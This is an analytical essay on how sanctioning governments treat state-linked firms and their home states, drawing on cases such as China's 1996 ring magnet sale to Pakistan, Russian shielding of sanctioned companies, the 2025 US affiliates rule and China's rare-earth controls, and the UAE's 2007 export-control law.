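In 2022 CSIS predicted that China might support Russia through smaller banks to protect its major ones. Three years later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that large Chinese banks generally complied when the threat of sanctions was credible, while a separate group of banks and payment companies handled forbidden trade.

The new routes have made evasion cheaper. After the 2024 threats, commissions on payments between Russia and China rose to as much as 12 percent. In April 2025 Reuters described a network called the "China Track", which sanctioned Russian banks had set up with banks in friendly countries. It adds up the payments in both directions and transfers only the difference, without using banks connected to the United States. Its fees start at 0.5 to 1 percent. The extra cost of a $1 million order could fall from as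 much as $120,000 to perhaps $10,000.

Iran can also sell oil without moving money across borders. Chinese oil buyers pay a Chinese financial company, Chuxin, which pays Chinese contractors to build infrastructure in Iran. An estimated $8.4 billion passed through this arrangement in 2024. Some Russian traders use cryptocurrency, but volatile prices and a thin market for large transactions limit its use.

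China's own payment system, CIPS, could eventually matter more. It settles payments in yuan and is supposed to reduce the threat of secondary sanctions. By August 2025 it had 176 direct participants and 1,552 other banks connected through them. Yet in January 2025 the dollar still accounted for over half of international transactions on SWIFT, the main messaging network for banks, compared with 4 percent for the yuan. Because of the risk of secondary sanctions, Beijing has also refused Russia's requests to connect CIPS to the Russian messaging system.

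New American sanctions still have an immediate effect, but it can fade within months. In January 2025 Treasury sanctioned two Russian oil companies and 183 tankers and insurers. Over the following months, China imported 9.1 percent less Russian oil than a year earlier. By April the state refiner Sinopec was buying again, and China's imports in the second quarter were nearly 10 percent higher than in the first. When Treasury sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies that October, the big Chinese state buyers immediately suspended seaborne purchases again. These buyers were oil companies rather than banks, but they faced the same kind of threat.

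In *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, a study of 20 American pressure campaigns, Kilcrease (2026) warns that large-scale adaptation weakens later campaigns as well as the current one. That is a reason to save the threat of secondary sanctions for important cases. But sanctions experts interviewed in Raufoglu's *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?* thought the August 2026 campaign against Iran could be effective only if Washington acted on its warnings. Analysts cited in CBS News' *If the U.S. wants to end the war with Iran* (2026) expected Iran to survive the campaign unless the United States imposed meaningful sanctions on China.

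## What if the company belongs to the state?

A government that sanctions a company but not its home state treats the two as separate. That is harder to do when the state owns the company, as Russia owned Glavkosmos and China owned many of the firms that supplied Pakistan and Iran. Officials then have to decide how much of the company's conduct to blame on the state, and whether a penalty on the company will hurt the state at all.

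### Four kinds of link

Suppose the trader in guidance units is state-owned. Its government could have appointed different managers and receives the profits, but may not have known about the sale. In April 1997 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, testified at the U.S. Senate's *Proliferation* (1997) hearing that Chinese firms, including government-owned ones, often decided on sensitive exports without asking the central authorities. State ownership does not prove that the state made the sale, but it gives other governments good reason to demand close supervision of the firm.

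A ruling party or an army can control a company without owning it. The company may have private shareholders and still answer to a party committee or a general who can dismiss its director. A government with that power may not have known about the first sale, but once it has seen the evidence, it cannot plausibly claim to be unable to prevent a second.

State contracts tie a company to the government less closely than state ownership does. An army can buy radios from a company without having any say in what the company sells abroad. The contracts matter mainly because the government can pressure the company by threatening to buy elsewhere.

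If a state orders a company to make a particular sale, the state is responsible for that sale under the International Law Commission's rule, whoever owns the company. Such an order is also the hardest link between the state and the sale to prove.

American laws often don't distinguish between these links. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2016 spending law that barred State Department grants to any entity "owned or controlled by, or an affiliate of" the Chinese military. Another provision required agencies to consider the risk from computer suppliers "owned, directed, or subsidized" by China, although a government is far more involved in a firm it directs than in one it only subsidizes. Loose wording does limited harm in laws like these, which only govern what Americans fund or buy, but it matters more in laws that impose punishments.

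### When a "person" is a whole industry

As the Norinco case showed, the American missile law can extend a penalty on one firm to several fields of government activity. The law applies when a foreign "person" knowingly trades in controlled missile technology. Under the U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, a seller of less sensitive items loses missile-related US contracts and export licences for two years. A seller of items in the most sensitive category, which includes complete missiles, loses all US government contracts and all licences for American arms. If the sale substantially helped another country's missile programme, the United States also bans imports of the seller's products.

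For most countries, the "person" is an individual, a company or a government body that operates as a business. The U.S. Code has a different definition for "countries with non-market economies", apart from former members of the Warsaw Pact. There the "person" is the government's missile, electronics, space and military aircraft activities. (The exception for the Warsaw Pact covered Russia, so the 1992 penalty on Glavkosmos stopped at the company.)

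If a Chinese state factory sells gyroscopes for missiles, a state satellite maker in another city can lose its access to American parts on the missile control list. Officials don't have to show that the satellite maker knew about the gyroscopes. If they find that the sale made a substantial contribution, the import ban can also cover the state's electronics.

Congress first wrote the clause in 1990 for countries where it "may be impossible to identify" the government body responsible. Without it, a state could have hidden the seller behind a ministry. A year later Congress replaced those words with the reference to non-market economies and narrowed "aircraft" to military aircraft. Since then the clause has applied even when officials know who made the sale.

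US officials knew that Norinco belonged to the Chinese state when they penalized it in September 2003. The State Department's *Imposition of Missile Proliferation Sanctions Against a Chinese Entity* (2003) waived the import ban on the Chinese government's programmes, but for two years it denied them missile-related US contracts and new licences for items on the missile control list.

Observers disagreed about whether to call such measures sanctions on a government. Boese (2003), in *U.S. Imposes More Proliferation Sanctions*, reported that Washington had sanctioned the Chinese government as well as Norinco, and had done something similar in September 2001. But a month before the Norinco penalty, the Congressional Research Service (2003) had described all eight rounds of Bush administration sanctions on China as aimed at "entities (not the government)". Boese's description fits the law better,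 because the penalties covered government programmes that had no part in the sale. The 1993 missile sanctions had also named China's national space agency, according to the Wisconsin Project. Washington has also applied the clause to North Korea, KOMID's home state.

More recently, the department has not invoked the clause. In September 2024 it sanctioned three companies from mainland China and Hong Kong, a Chinese citizen and a Pakistani company under the same law. The State Department's *Imposition of Missile Proliferation Sanctions on Three PRC Entities* (2024) includes an import ban that applies only to the named parties, and it does not mention Chinese government activities, even to waive the penalty on them. It gives no reason for the change. Officials may have thought that these sellers had little connection to the state, or they may have wanted to avoid a wider dispute.

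### The ring magnets

In December 1994 a Chinese company agreed to sell Pakistan 5,000 custom-made ring magnets for $70,000, according to the Hoover Institution. The magnets are part of centrifuge bearings. The buyer was A.Q. Khan's laboratory, whose enrichment plant was closed to international inspectors. The seller was the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, which Iran Watch's *China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation (CNEIC)* describes as the trading arm of the state's China National Nuclear Corporation.

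American intelligence learned of the sale in 1995, and the *Washington Times* reported it in February 1996. Senators immediately asked about penalties. A speaker in the U.S. Senate's *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan* (1996) pointed out that the law required the United States to block Export-Import Bank financing for the supplying country. But Einhorn later explained that the penalty depended on whether the Chinese government had "willfully aided or abetted" Pakistan's programme, so proof that a state-owned company had made the sale was not enough.

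For about three months, while the two governments negotiated, Washington acted as if the sanctions were already in force and approved no new Export-Import Bank loans for China. Einhorn thought this threat helped produce a settlement. The hold put pressure on the Chinese state rather than on the seller, before anyone had decided whether the state was at fault.

Secretary of State Warren Christopher and his Chinese counterpart, Qian Qichen, worked out the framework of an agreement in The Hague on April 19. On May 10 the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions, and the next day China publicly pledged not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to inspectors. China had also specifically agreed not to sell ring magnets to countries without nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*. The agreement had no enforcement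 procedure.

### What Beijing knew

Throughout the talks China refused to confirm or deny the sale, but its officials said that any such sale would have been too routine to interest senior leaders. The Clinton administration found this credible. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1996), the president's spokesman said that central authorities might not normally regulate a $70,000 sale and that local companies had a fair amount of autonomy. He also said that the magnets were not on the international list of nuclear items that trigger inspections. Einhorn added that China's export controls treated the magnets as general commercial goods.

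Several members of Congress did not believe that China's leaders were unaware of the transfer. Senator Ted Stevens told Einhorn that, knowing China, he did not see how they could have been. A speaker at the House International Relations Committee's *U.S. Nonproliferation Policy* hearing went further and alleged that Chinese officials had "orchestrated" it. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, told the U.S. Senate subcommittee that the company was an arm of the Chinese government and had sold specialized parts directly to a secret weapons facility. In his opinion, the sale broke China's obligations under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty whether or not its leaders had known about it.

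Einhorn first said that the sale did not amount to willful help by the Chinese government. Under questioning from Senator Carl Levin, he corrected himself and agreed that officials had been unable to determine whether it did. The administration had therefore not cleared Beijing, and the sanctions lapsed for lack of proof.

Both sides could agree on most of the facts. Somebody in the state nuclear industry must have known that a Pakistani enrichment laboratory had ordered 5,000 custom-made magnets. The administration counted only what senior central officials knew, while Milhollin counted the company's knowledge as the state's. The administration's test is closer to the ordinary rule of attribution, but it gives leaders a reason not to ask what their companies sell. Einhorn seemed to recognize this when he said that if a government kept failing to act after others had shown it such transactions,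 its neglect would become almost a conscious policy.

### After the pledge

Neither the company nor the Chinese state received a formal penalty. Chinese officials told Washington that they had removed and punished the person in charge of the company, though Einhorn did not know what the punishment was. Einhorn thought they had acted out of embarrassment over the publicity.

In October 1996 the *Washington Times* reported that the same company had allegedly sold a special furnace and diagnostic equipment to uninspected nuclear facilities in Pakistan. Eurasia Review's *China’s Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan* says the story was based on a CIA report dated September 14, four months after the pledge. Chinese technicians were reportedly preparing to install the equipment at that time. The State Department did not conclude that China had broken its pledge, according to a table compiled for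 the U.S. Senate subcommittee. The company may have agreed to the sale before May, but if the allegation was true, it was still carrying out the forbidden sale afterwards.

The government's conduct was more encouraging. By April 1997 Einhorn saw no basis for concluding that China had breached the pledge, and he said its nuclear authorities had tightened their export reviews. Milhollin, who thought the administration's policy had failed on missiles and chemicals, conceded it was working "a little bit" on nuclear exports. A pledge covering every Chinese supplier was probably worth more than a penalty on one trading company. The pledge may have done less to slow Pakistan, which could make the magnets itself, and it left China free to cooperate with Iran because Iran had signed the treaty.

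James Lilley, a former US ambassador to China, objected to the size of the threatened penalty. He estimated that $10 billion to $20 billion in loans was at risk, at least 140,000 times the price of the magnets. He thought no president would carry out such a threat while American companies wanted to expand in China. The three-month hold suggests he was partly wrong, because a temporary penalty can be credible even when a permanent one is not.

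Congress responded to the case in September 1996 by adding language on "persons" to the Export-Import Bank Act, apparently so that the United States could penalize a supplier for its own conduct without proof against its government.

### Khatam al-Anbiya

In the ring magnet case, the company may have acted without its government's knowledge. The distinction between company and state makes little sense for Khatam al-Anbiya, an Iranian engineering and construction company that is part of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Guard is a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Iran’s Missile and UAV Programs* names the Guard among the bodies that produce the country's missiles and drones.

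The United States can ask China to stop a Hong Kong trader from selling parts to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Asking Iran to restrain Khatam al-Anbiya in the same way would be pointless, because the company serves the Guard, one of the institutions whose conduct the United States wants to change. Sanctioning the company penalizes part of the Iranian state, and the company has no separate management to win over with a promise of relief.

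Treating one Iranian company as part of the state does not mean treating all of them that way. Some are private exporters that have never worked for the Guard.

### Who bears the loss

Some officials argue that sanctioning a state firm also punishes the state, because the state owns the firm. Whether it does depends on what the firm earns abroad and how easily the government can replace it.

Suppose a state-owned manufacturer makes a $20 million profit on $100 million of annual sales to Americans, and a sanction ends those sales. The government can replace that profit from its budget, which leaves the managers no financial reason to change what they sell. The government then bears that loss, but $20 million may be too little to matter to a large state. It also loses $100 million in foreign currency, which it cannot replace by printing its own. The loss of foreign currency matters to a country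 short of dollars and much less to one with ample reserves.

A firm that sells mainly to its own army is even easier to protect, because the army can pay it more. Norinco was more exposed. In May 2003, the Arms Control Association's *Sanctions Firms in China, Iran, and Moldova* said that month's penalties would probably affect Norinco most because it did so much business in the United States. Norinco later apparently withdrew from missile sales to Iran, which shows that a sanction can change a state firm's behavior. But nobody has published how much of Norinco's reported losses the Chinese government covered, so the withdrawal doesn't show whether the sanction hurt the state.

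Blocking a state firm's imports may hurt the state that owns it more than blocking its exports. The company that sold the ring magnets also imported machinery, computers and electronic components for China's nuclear industry. A subsidy could have made up for the $70,000 it earned from Pakistan, but not for the loss of an American machine that nobody else made.

Lilley recalled that in 1991, after Chinese missile sales to Pakistan, the Bush administration withheld satellites and Cray supercomputers because China particularly wanted them. By his account, the missile sales stopped for about 11 months. He admitted that Washington could not repeat this success because China had since found other suppliers.

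### Private companies on the Pentagon's list

The dispute over state links now extends to large private companies. In June 2026 the US Defense Department added Alibaba, an e-commerce company, and Baidu, a search and artificial intelligence company, to its list of "Chinese military companies". The law behind the list covers companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States and support China's strategy of military-civil fusion, which uses civilian companies and technology for military purposes. Frontado (2026), in *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*, noted that the list had previously focused on defence, surveillance and state-owned industrial groups.

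*Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu 2026) reported that both companies strongly rejected the description. (Frontado and Liu write for the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns.) The list now has 188 entries, up from 134. Legal experts told Liu that being listed damages a company's reputation and could lead to limits on American investment. Investors were fairly calm. Alibaba's shares fell 1.43 percent that day, and Baidu's rose 0.52 percent.

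The companies and the Pentagon may partly be talking about different links. Alibaba could truthfully say that the Chinese army neither owns nor controls it and still meet the legal test if its technology supports the fusion strategy. An older list had a test that sounds stricter, but it covered companies merely "affiliated" with the military or a government ministry as well as those they owned or controlled.

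Even that test was hard to defend in court. *Alternate Realities* (Hawes and Li, 2023) describes how two Chinese companies, the phone maker Xiaomi and the technology firm Luokung, challenged their listings and won injunctions in 2021. The judge doubted that the list was critical to national security because the Pentagon had published nothing under the 1998 law until 2020. A third company, Gowin Semiconductor, dropped its lawsuit after the Biden administration took it off the list.

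Hawes and Li consider the process arbitrary and call military-civil fusion a vague concept that has covered companies with no clear military ties. They also point out that the broader tests could arguably cover American companies whose products Chinese police may use. Recent changes give their criticism some support. The Pentagon removed two Chinese memory-chip makers from its list in February 2026 and put them back in June, although their links to the state probably changed little in those four months. But two injunctions under the older law do not show that the new listings are wrong, and some of the evidence for those listings may be secret.

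The Pentagon's listing of Alibaba and Baidu may justify an American decision not to buy from them, but it is not an accusation that either company supplied a foreign weapons programme. Punishing either one for proliferation would require evidence of a particular transfer. Blaming the Chinese government would also require evidence that it ordered the transfer or failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

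## Does a government restrain its firm or defend it?

A government that learns of a forbidden sale by one of its firms can police the firm, do nothing, or take the firm's side. A simple model compares the cost of policing with the likely cost of inaction. The state polices the firm if

C < sF + pP

Here C is the burden of policing, in inspectors, prosecutors and political effort. F is the firm's loss from a company sanction, and s is the share of that loss that the state bears through lost taxes, lost jobs or subsidies. P is the loss from a state penalty, and p is the chance that a foreign government will impose that penalty.

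The following figures are invented. Policing the trader in guidance units costs its home state 10. A sanction on the trader costs it 30, and the state bears a quarter of that. A penalty on the state would cost it 200.

| Measure | Expected loss from inaction | Does the state police the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Company sanction | 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 | No |
| State penalty, 20 percent chance | 200 × 0.20 = 40 | Yes |
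| State penalty, 4 percent chance | 200 × 0.04 = 8 | No |
| Company sanction plus state penalty, 4 percent chance | 7.5 + 8 = 15.5 | Yes |

If the home state can retaliate, the chance of a penalty against it falls from 20 to 4 percent, because the government threatening the penalty hesitates to impose it. The home state restrains its firm only if it thinks a state penalty is more than 5 percent likely, but a company sanction lowers that threshold to 1.25 percent. Sanctioning the firm can therefore make up for a weak threat against its government.

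This works only if the company sanction stays in place. If the home state can get it lifted, as China did for ZTE, the expected loss falls back to 8 and the state does nothing. Retaliation that reduces the expected loss to 8 is better for the state than policing only if it costs less than 2. A threat that works immediately may cost almost nothing, but a state that has to carry it out can lose export sales and customers.

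The model also omits several things that can change the answer. If the forbidden trade earns the state 6 in taxes or influence, the total cost of stopping it rises to 16, and even the two measures together are not enough to make the state act. Weak policing has a similar effect. If the state spends 10 but prevents only half the expected loss of 15.5, it saves 7.75 and would do better not to act. A government might also restrain a firm quietly but refuse, out of pride, to do so after a public ultimatum. It may police a firm to please an ally, or it may leave the firm alone because it expects the ally to forgive it, as Pakistan could after 2001.

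### How Russia shielded its firms

The invented state bears a quarter of its firm's loss, but a real government can choose to bear more. Ahn and Ludema (2017), in *The Sword and the Shield*, studied that choice in Russia after the United States and the European Union sanctioned Russian companies and individuals over the annexation of Crimea in 2014. (Ahn was an economist at the US State Department, one of the agencies that carried out the sanctions.)

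In this theory, a sanction raises a firm's costs by cutting off foreign supplies. The government may want the firm's products badly enough to nationalize it rather than let it close. The government can then take the firm's profits in good times, but it also has to cover the losses in bad ones, including losses from sanctions.

Ahn and Ludema tested this with company accounts for 2012 to 2016. They identified 584 firms that were on the sanctions lists or had links to a listed individual, and found 545 of them in a commercial database. They added 2,392 subsidiaries and compared the combined group with about 78,000 unsanctioned firms in the same countries and industries. The price of oil collapsed in 2014, so simply comparing Russian firms before and after sanctions would have mixed the effect of sanctions with that of cheap oil. They instead measured how much more the sanctioned firms' results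 changed than those of their unsanctioned peers. Before 2014 the two groups had grown at similar rates, which supports the comparison.

On average, a sanctioned firm lost about a quarter of its revenue, half of its assets and a third of its employees relative to its peers. To test whether the government protected the firms it needed, the study combined three official Russian lists of companies important to national security, the economy or the financial system. The lists contained 374 "strategic" firms, 40 of them under sanctions. The percentages below are converted from the study's logarithmic estimates.

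| Change relative to unsanctioned peers | Other sanctioned firms | Strategic sanctioned firms |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −27 percent | −1 percent |
| Assets | −51 percent | −32 percent |
| Employees | −35 percent | −20 percent |

Sanctions made non-strategic firms about 3 percentage points more likely to close, but had no such effect on strategic firms. News reports suggest how the state helped strategic firms. In April 2014, a month after the first sanctions, the Russian government gave Bank Rossiya the sole contract to service the $36 billion domestic electricity market. VTB, another sanctioned bank, asked for $5.4 billion in state capital.

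With only 40 strategic firms, the estimates are imprecise. By the usual 95 percent standard, the results are consistent with shielding that offset anywhere from almost none of the lost revenue to more than all of it. Ahn and Ludema also used versions of the official lists from 2015, after sanctions had begun, so Moscow may have listed some firms because it already planned to help them. In estimates that accounted for strategic importance, state ownership made no clear difference, although that result was even less precise.

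The cost to Russia is uncertain too. The 2017 draft estimated that compensating strategic firms for lost revenue cost $13 billion or more. In *The Sword and the Shield*, a set of slides on the same research, Ahn (2022) estimated that shielding had spared them $77 billion in losses. He argued that a shielded firm is still a good target because the government has to pay for the shield. He quoted Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on military strategy, who compared this to firing at someone in a bullet-proof vest. If the vest was expensive, the bullet has imposed a cost even without causing injury.

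In the model, full shielding raises the state's share from a quarter of the 30 to all of it, well above the cost of policing. A company sanction on a strategic firm would then be enough to make the state act, as it would be at any share above a third. But with the managers protected, the sanction's effect would depend entirely on their government's response. The Russian study can't show what that response would be in a proliferation case. It did not test whether sanctions changed policy, and Russia had much more at stake in Crimea than a home state usually has in one firm's exports.

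Other research suggests that shielding can go further. Using data on more than 600,000 Russian firms, Nigmatulina (2022) found in *Sanctions and misallocation. How sanctioned firms won and Russia lost* that sanctioned firms gained 21 percent in revenue and 35 percent in capital compared with others. She attributed these gains to subsidies, government contracts and loans. Her result contradicts the average losses that Ahn and Ludema found. The samples may explain part of the difference, since hers covered sanctions up to 2020 and many more Russian firms, while theirs included firms abroad. Both studies found that the state protected some sanctioned firms.

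Government money helps a firm less when sanctions cut off parts it cannot buy elsewhere. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, studied the much broader export restrictions that followed the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia's imports of the restricted goods fell by 27 percent through 2023, despite rerouting through other countries. Firms that had relied on those goods cut output by 14 percent and sold less to the Russian government. A government that wants to protect such a firm has to find another supplier or persuade the sanctioning state to lift the restrictions.

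### The affiliates rule and rare earths

China pressured the sanctioning state in 2025, in a dispute that began partly over subsidiaries of listed companies. The Entity List did not automatically cover these subsidiaries, and Commerce tried to close that gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the affiliates rule.

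The rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties, copying Treasury's 50 percent rule. Exporters had to find out who owned their customers, and the bureau could penalize them even for good-faith mistakes. If they could not determine what share of a customer belonged to listed parties, they had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exemption. A temporary licence allowed some transactions to continue until late November.

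Although the rule named no country, it restricted many Chinese companies at once without any finding about their own conduct. To Beijing, it therefore resembled a penalty on the state more than a single listing would have. In October, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) complained that the United States had introduced several restrictions, including new Entity List entries, within 20 days of trade talks in Madrid.

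On October 9 China announced export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), even foreign exporters would need Beijing's approval to sell certain goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths, including equipment for making chips and AI devices. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) noted that China had never before applied its export controls to foreign-made goods in this way. The package also included a Chinese 50 percent rule for affiliates of companies on China's lists.

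In response, Washington announced 100 percent tariffs and export controls on key software, and Beijing promised to retaliate, according to Caixin's *Beijing Defends Rare Earth Curbs as U.S. Threatens New Tariffs* (2025). The two presidents met in South Korea at the end of October. In November the Commerce Department suspended the affiliates rule, which had been in force for about six weeks, for a year, and China suspended its October controls for the same period.

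On September 23, 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that the truce would continue until January 10, 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security then extended its one-year suspension of the affiliates rule to that date, and China did the same for its suspension of the October controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). As of early December 2026, both measures are suspended but not repealed. The affiliates rule will return in January unless Commerce extends the suspension again or changes the rule.

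China also kept some of its leverage throughout. It had required licences for seven other rare earths since April 2025, and that requirement never lapsed, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in magnets for electric vehicles and missiles. China has suspended until January 27 a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

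### Was China defending its firms?

The sequence fits the model. A home state threatened a loss the other side could not easily accept, and the other side suspended its measure. While the suspension lasts, a listed company can again set up a subsidiary that the Entity List does not cover.

However, the affiliates rule was probably not the only cause of the October controls. China announced them ten days after the rule took effect, which is little time to draft several technical regulations, so officials may have prepared at least some of them in advance. The two governments were also fighting over tariffs. China's commerce ministry said instead that the controls served world peace and the country's nonproliferation obligations (CGTN (2025)).

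Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, were cautious about that explanation in June 2026. They noted that China's controls go far beyond the lists of weapons-related goods that groups of supplier states have agreed on. In their account, China used controls on critical materials to respond first to American technology restrictions and later to tariffs. They also criticized the Trump administration for using export controls as bargaining chips.

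A European case bears more directly on whether a state defends firms that supply a foreign military. The EU sanctioned Chinese companies that it accused of sending weapons systems or goods with military uses to Russia's arms industry. A day later, China restricted exports to several European companies. China said it was responding to their arms sales to Taiwan, but the timing suggests it was also responding to the EU sanctions.

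Bromley and Maletta warned that such exchanges damage cooperation against proliferation. Supplier states need to trust one another's technical reasons for controlling a product, and that trust weakens when governments impose controls suddenly and trade them away in a tariff negotiation. Retaliation also has a disadvantage for China, because the EU and other customers are now trying to produce more critical materials themselves, and each new supplier would weaken China's next threat.

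### The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law

China has also built a legal system for retaliating against named companies and people. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, adopted in June 2021, covers anyone who helps draft, approve or carry out foreign restrictions on China or Chinese parties. The foreign ministry can bar them from entering China, freeze their assets there and forbid dealings with them, much as Treasury does with blocking sanctions.

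China listed two parties in 2022, seven in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 39 in 2025, according to the law firm WilmerHale. China exempted five of the 39 from enforcement after the presidents' meeting (*China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire*).

China's commerce ministry has two lists of its own, so the lower number for 2025 does not mean that China retaliated less that year. The Unreliable Entity List, which can stop a foreign company from trading with China or investing there, grew by three companies in 2024 and 76 in 2025. In 2025 the ministry also put 82 parties on an export control list that works much like the American Entity List. China could easily use these lists in the truce by suspending the bans. In November 2026 it extended its suspension of trade and investment bans on 11 American entities (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity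 list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026)) and of export bans on 16 (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)).

China has used the 2021 law cautiously. Most of the companies it has listed are American arms makers that sell weapons to Taiwan and do little or no business in China, so they lose almost nothing. Palmer Luckey, a founder of the arms company Anduril, called his own listing a Christmas gift. In December 2025 China listed Northrop Grumman's systems subsidiary rather than the parent company, and listed Boeing only as "Boeing in St. Louis", where it builds military aircraft. WilmerHale saw this as a way to spare companies whose civilian products China needs.

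The law could matter more to a bank or parts supplier that does a lot of business in China, since it might face penalties from both sides. So far, China has mostly used the law to protest arms sales to Taiwan rather than to punish companies for obeying nonproliferation sanctions. The rare-earth controls were far stronger retaliation because American manufacturers needed the materials.

### Do large states defend their firms more?

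Some of the best-known cases suggest that strong states defend their firms and weak ones restrain them. China sought relief for ZTE, and it detained two Canadians after Canada arrested Huawei's Meng Wanzhou, while Macau responded to the pressure on Banco Delta Asia by tightening its banking laws. Other cases contradict this pattern. Russia overruled Glavkosmos on its rocket engine deal with India, Chinese police investigated Dandong Hongxiang, and Pakistan, a much weaker state than either, protected A.Q. Khan.

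A state's size affects several parts of the model. A large state can threaten stronger retaliation and has a bigger budget for compensating firms, but it can also afford more inspectors and police one trader at trivial cost. A small state may have no way to retaliate against Washington unless it controls something Washington needs. In 2001, for example, Washington needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda.

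A state's leverage may therefore explain its response better than its size does. China was already very large in 1996, when it responded to a threat to its American export credit by pledging not to assist uninspected nuclear facilities. In 2025 it responded to American restrictions with controls on materials that American industry could not easily replace. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two disputes differ in many ways and China had also become much richer.

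A proper test would start from a complete list of penalties rather than famous cases. The INKSNA round of March 2017 would be a good starting point because it covered 10 countries at once and many of the penalties came under the same law. Researchers could record what each home government did over the next two years, such as prosecuting the firm, revoking its licence, compensating it, retaliating or doing nothing. They could then compare these responses with the size of each country's economy, its trade with the United States, and its control of goods or military access that Washington needed. If size matters more, large states should defend their firms more often even when they have little leverage. If leverage matters more, small states that have it should defend their firms about as often as large states do.

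Researchers would also need to know which penalties Washington considered but did not impose. If officials avoid sanctioning firms from powerful states, a list of imposed penalties leaves out some of the cases in which governments most successfully defended their firms. Such avoidance may have contributed to the delay in listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. The list also leaves out small states that stopped a sale after a private warning.

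Public statements do not reliably show what a government did. China rejected the American charges against Li Fangwei and may have jailed him five years later. A researcher who recorded only the rejection would conclude that China defended him, so the study would need court files, company records and, eventually, declassified diplomatic cables.

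## Which governments tightened their laws under pressure?

In 2007 the United Arab Emirates passed its first comprehensive export-control law, months after the United States threatened stricter licensing for whole countries. China issued export regulations in 2002, after eleven years of American missile sanctions. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010, six years after the Khan affair exposed a factory there that made centrifuge parts. American pressure preceded all three laws, but each government also had other reasons to act. Stopping the trade is also much harder than passing a law against it.

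| Home state | Outside pressure | Law | Other reasons to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Penalties on Dubai traders in 2004 and 2006, threat of country-wide licensing in February 2007 | Federal law of August 2007, amended in 2008 | UN sanctions on Iran, plans for nuclear power |
| Malaysia | Exposure in 2004, visits by American officials in 2009 | Strategic Trade Act of 2010 | Resolution 1540 |
| China | Missile sanctions in 1991 and 1993, many later penalties on firms | Missile pledges of 1992, 1994 and 2000, regulations of 2002 | Its own security, its reputation |

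### The Emirates: from Mayrow to a law

Dubai, the UAE's commercial centre, is a convenient place to hide a shipment's destination. The UAE has the Persian Gulf's largest seaport and airport, and companies in its free zones pay no import or export duties. The Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* lists diversions going back to 1982, when a West German dealer sent 70 tons of heavy water from China through Dubai to India and Argentina. The centrifuge parts bound for Libya that Italian authorities seized in 2003 had also passed through Dubai.

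Washington first penalized individual trading companies. In April 2004 it sanctioned a UAE company, Elmstone Service and Trading, for supplying Iran. Two years later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Order Concerning Mayrow General Trading and Related Entities* (2006) required a licence for anything subject to US export rules that went to Mayrow, a Dubai company, or its affiliates. The bureau said it was protecting coalition forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. In September the bureau's *Amendment to General Order No. 3* (2006) added nine more parties.

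American prosecutors later alleged that Mayrow's managers bought American electronic parts that could be used in improvised bombs and sent them to Iran. The alleged scheme ran from January 2004 to November 2006, so it seems to have continued for five months after the first order. Emirati officials were not convinced, and in 2008 they were still asking how Washington had singled out Mayrow from all the companies in the world, according to a State Department cable (2008).

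These measures against companies did not lead the UAE to adopt an export law. Christopher Padilla, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, then pressed the government directly. In a speech summarized in ExportLawBlog's *BIS to UAE*, he complained of an "alarming lack of oversight" and said the United States would take unspecified steps unless the UAE adopted controls within months. He added that American officials had raised the problem for years and provided technical help.

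On February 26, 2007, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a new category of countries, "Destinations of Diversion Concern", in *Country Group C* (2007). Exporters would need more licences for every customer in a listed country, honest or not. The criteria for listing a country included the volume of goods passing through it and the weakness of its controls. The proposal named no country, but ExportLawBlog thought it was a warning to the UAE. In *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)*, a report for Congress, Katzman (2007) confirmed that the administration had threatened to list the country, and traced the threat to the Khan and Elmstone cases.

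A threat to restrict export licenses suited the UAE. The country was too wealthy to receive American military aid, so Washington had little aid to withhold, but Dubai depended on trade and would have suffered if American goods had arrived late or not at all.

The Emirati cabinet approved a draft export law in March, and the economy minister, Sheikha Lubna al-Qassimi, held talks in Washington. By mid-March, less than three weeks after the proposal, Padilla had told American officials that the UAE would not be on the list, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted in *UAE Moved From Naughty to Nice List* (Burns, 2007). The UAE's advisory parliament approved the law in April, and the government enacted it in August.

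The timing is strong evidence that the threat mattered, although officials probably started drafting before February, perhaps after Padilla's earlier warning. The UAE also had other reasons to act. In December 2006 the Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear and missile programmes that required every state to stop such shipments. Earlier that year, an uproar in Congress had forced a Dubai state company to give up its American port operations, so the government may have wanted to improve its reputation in Washington.

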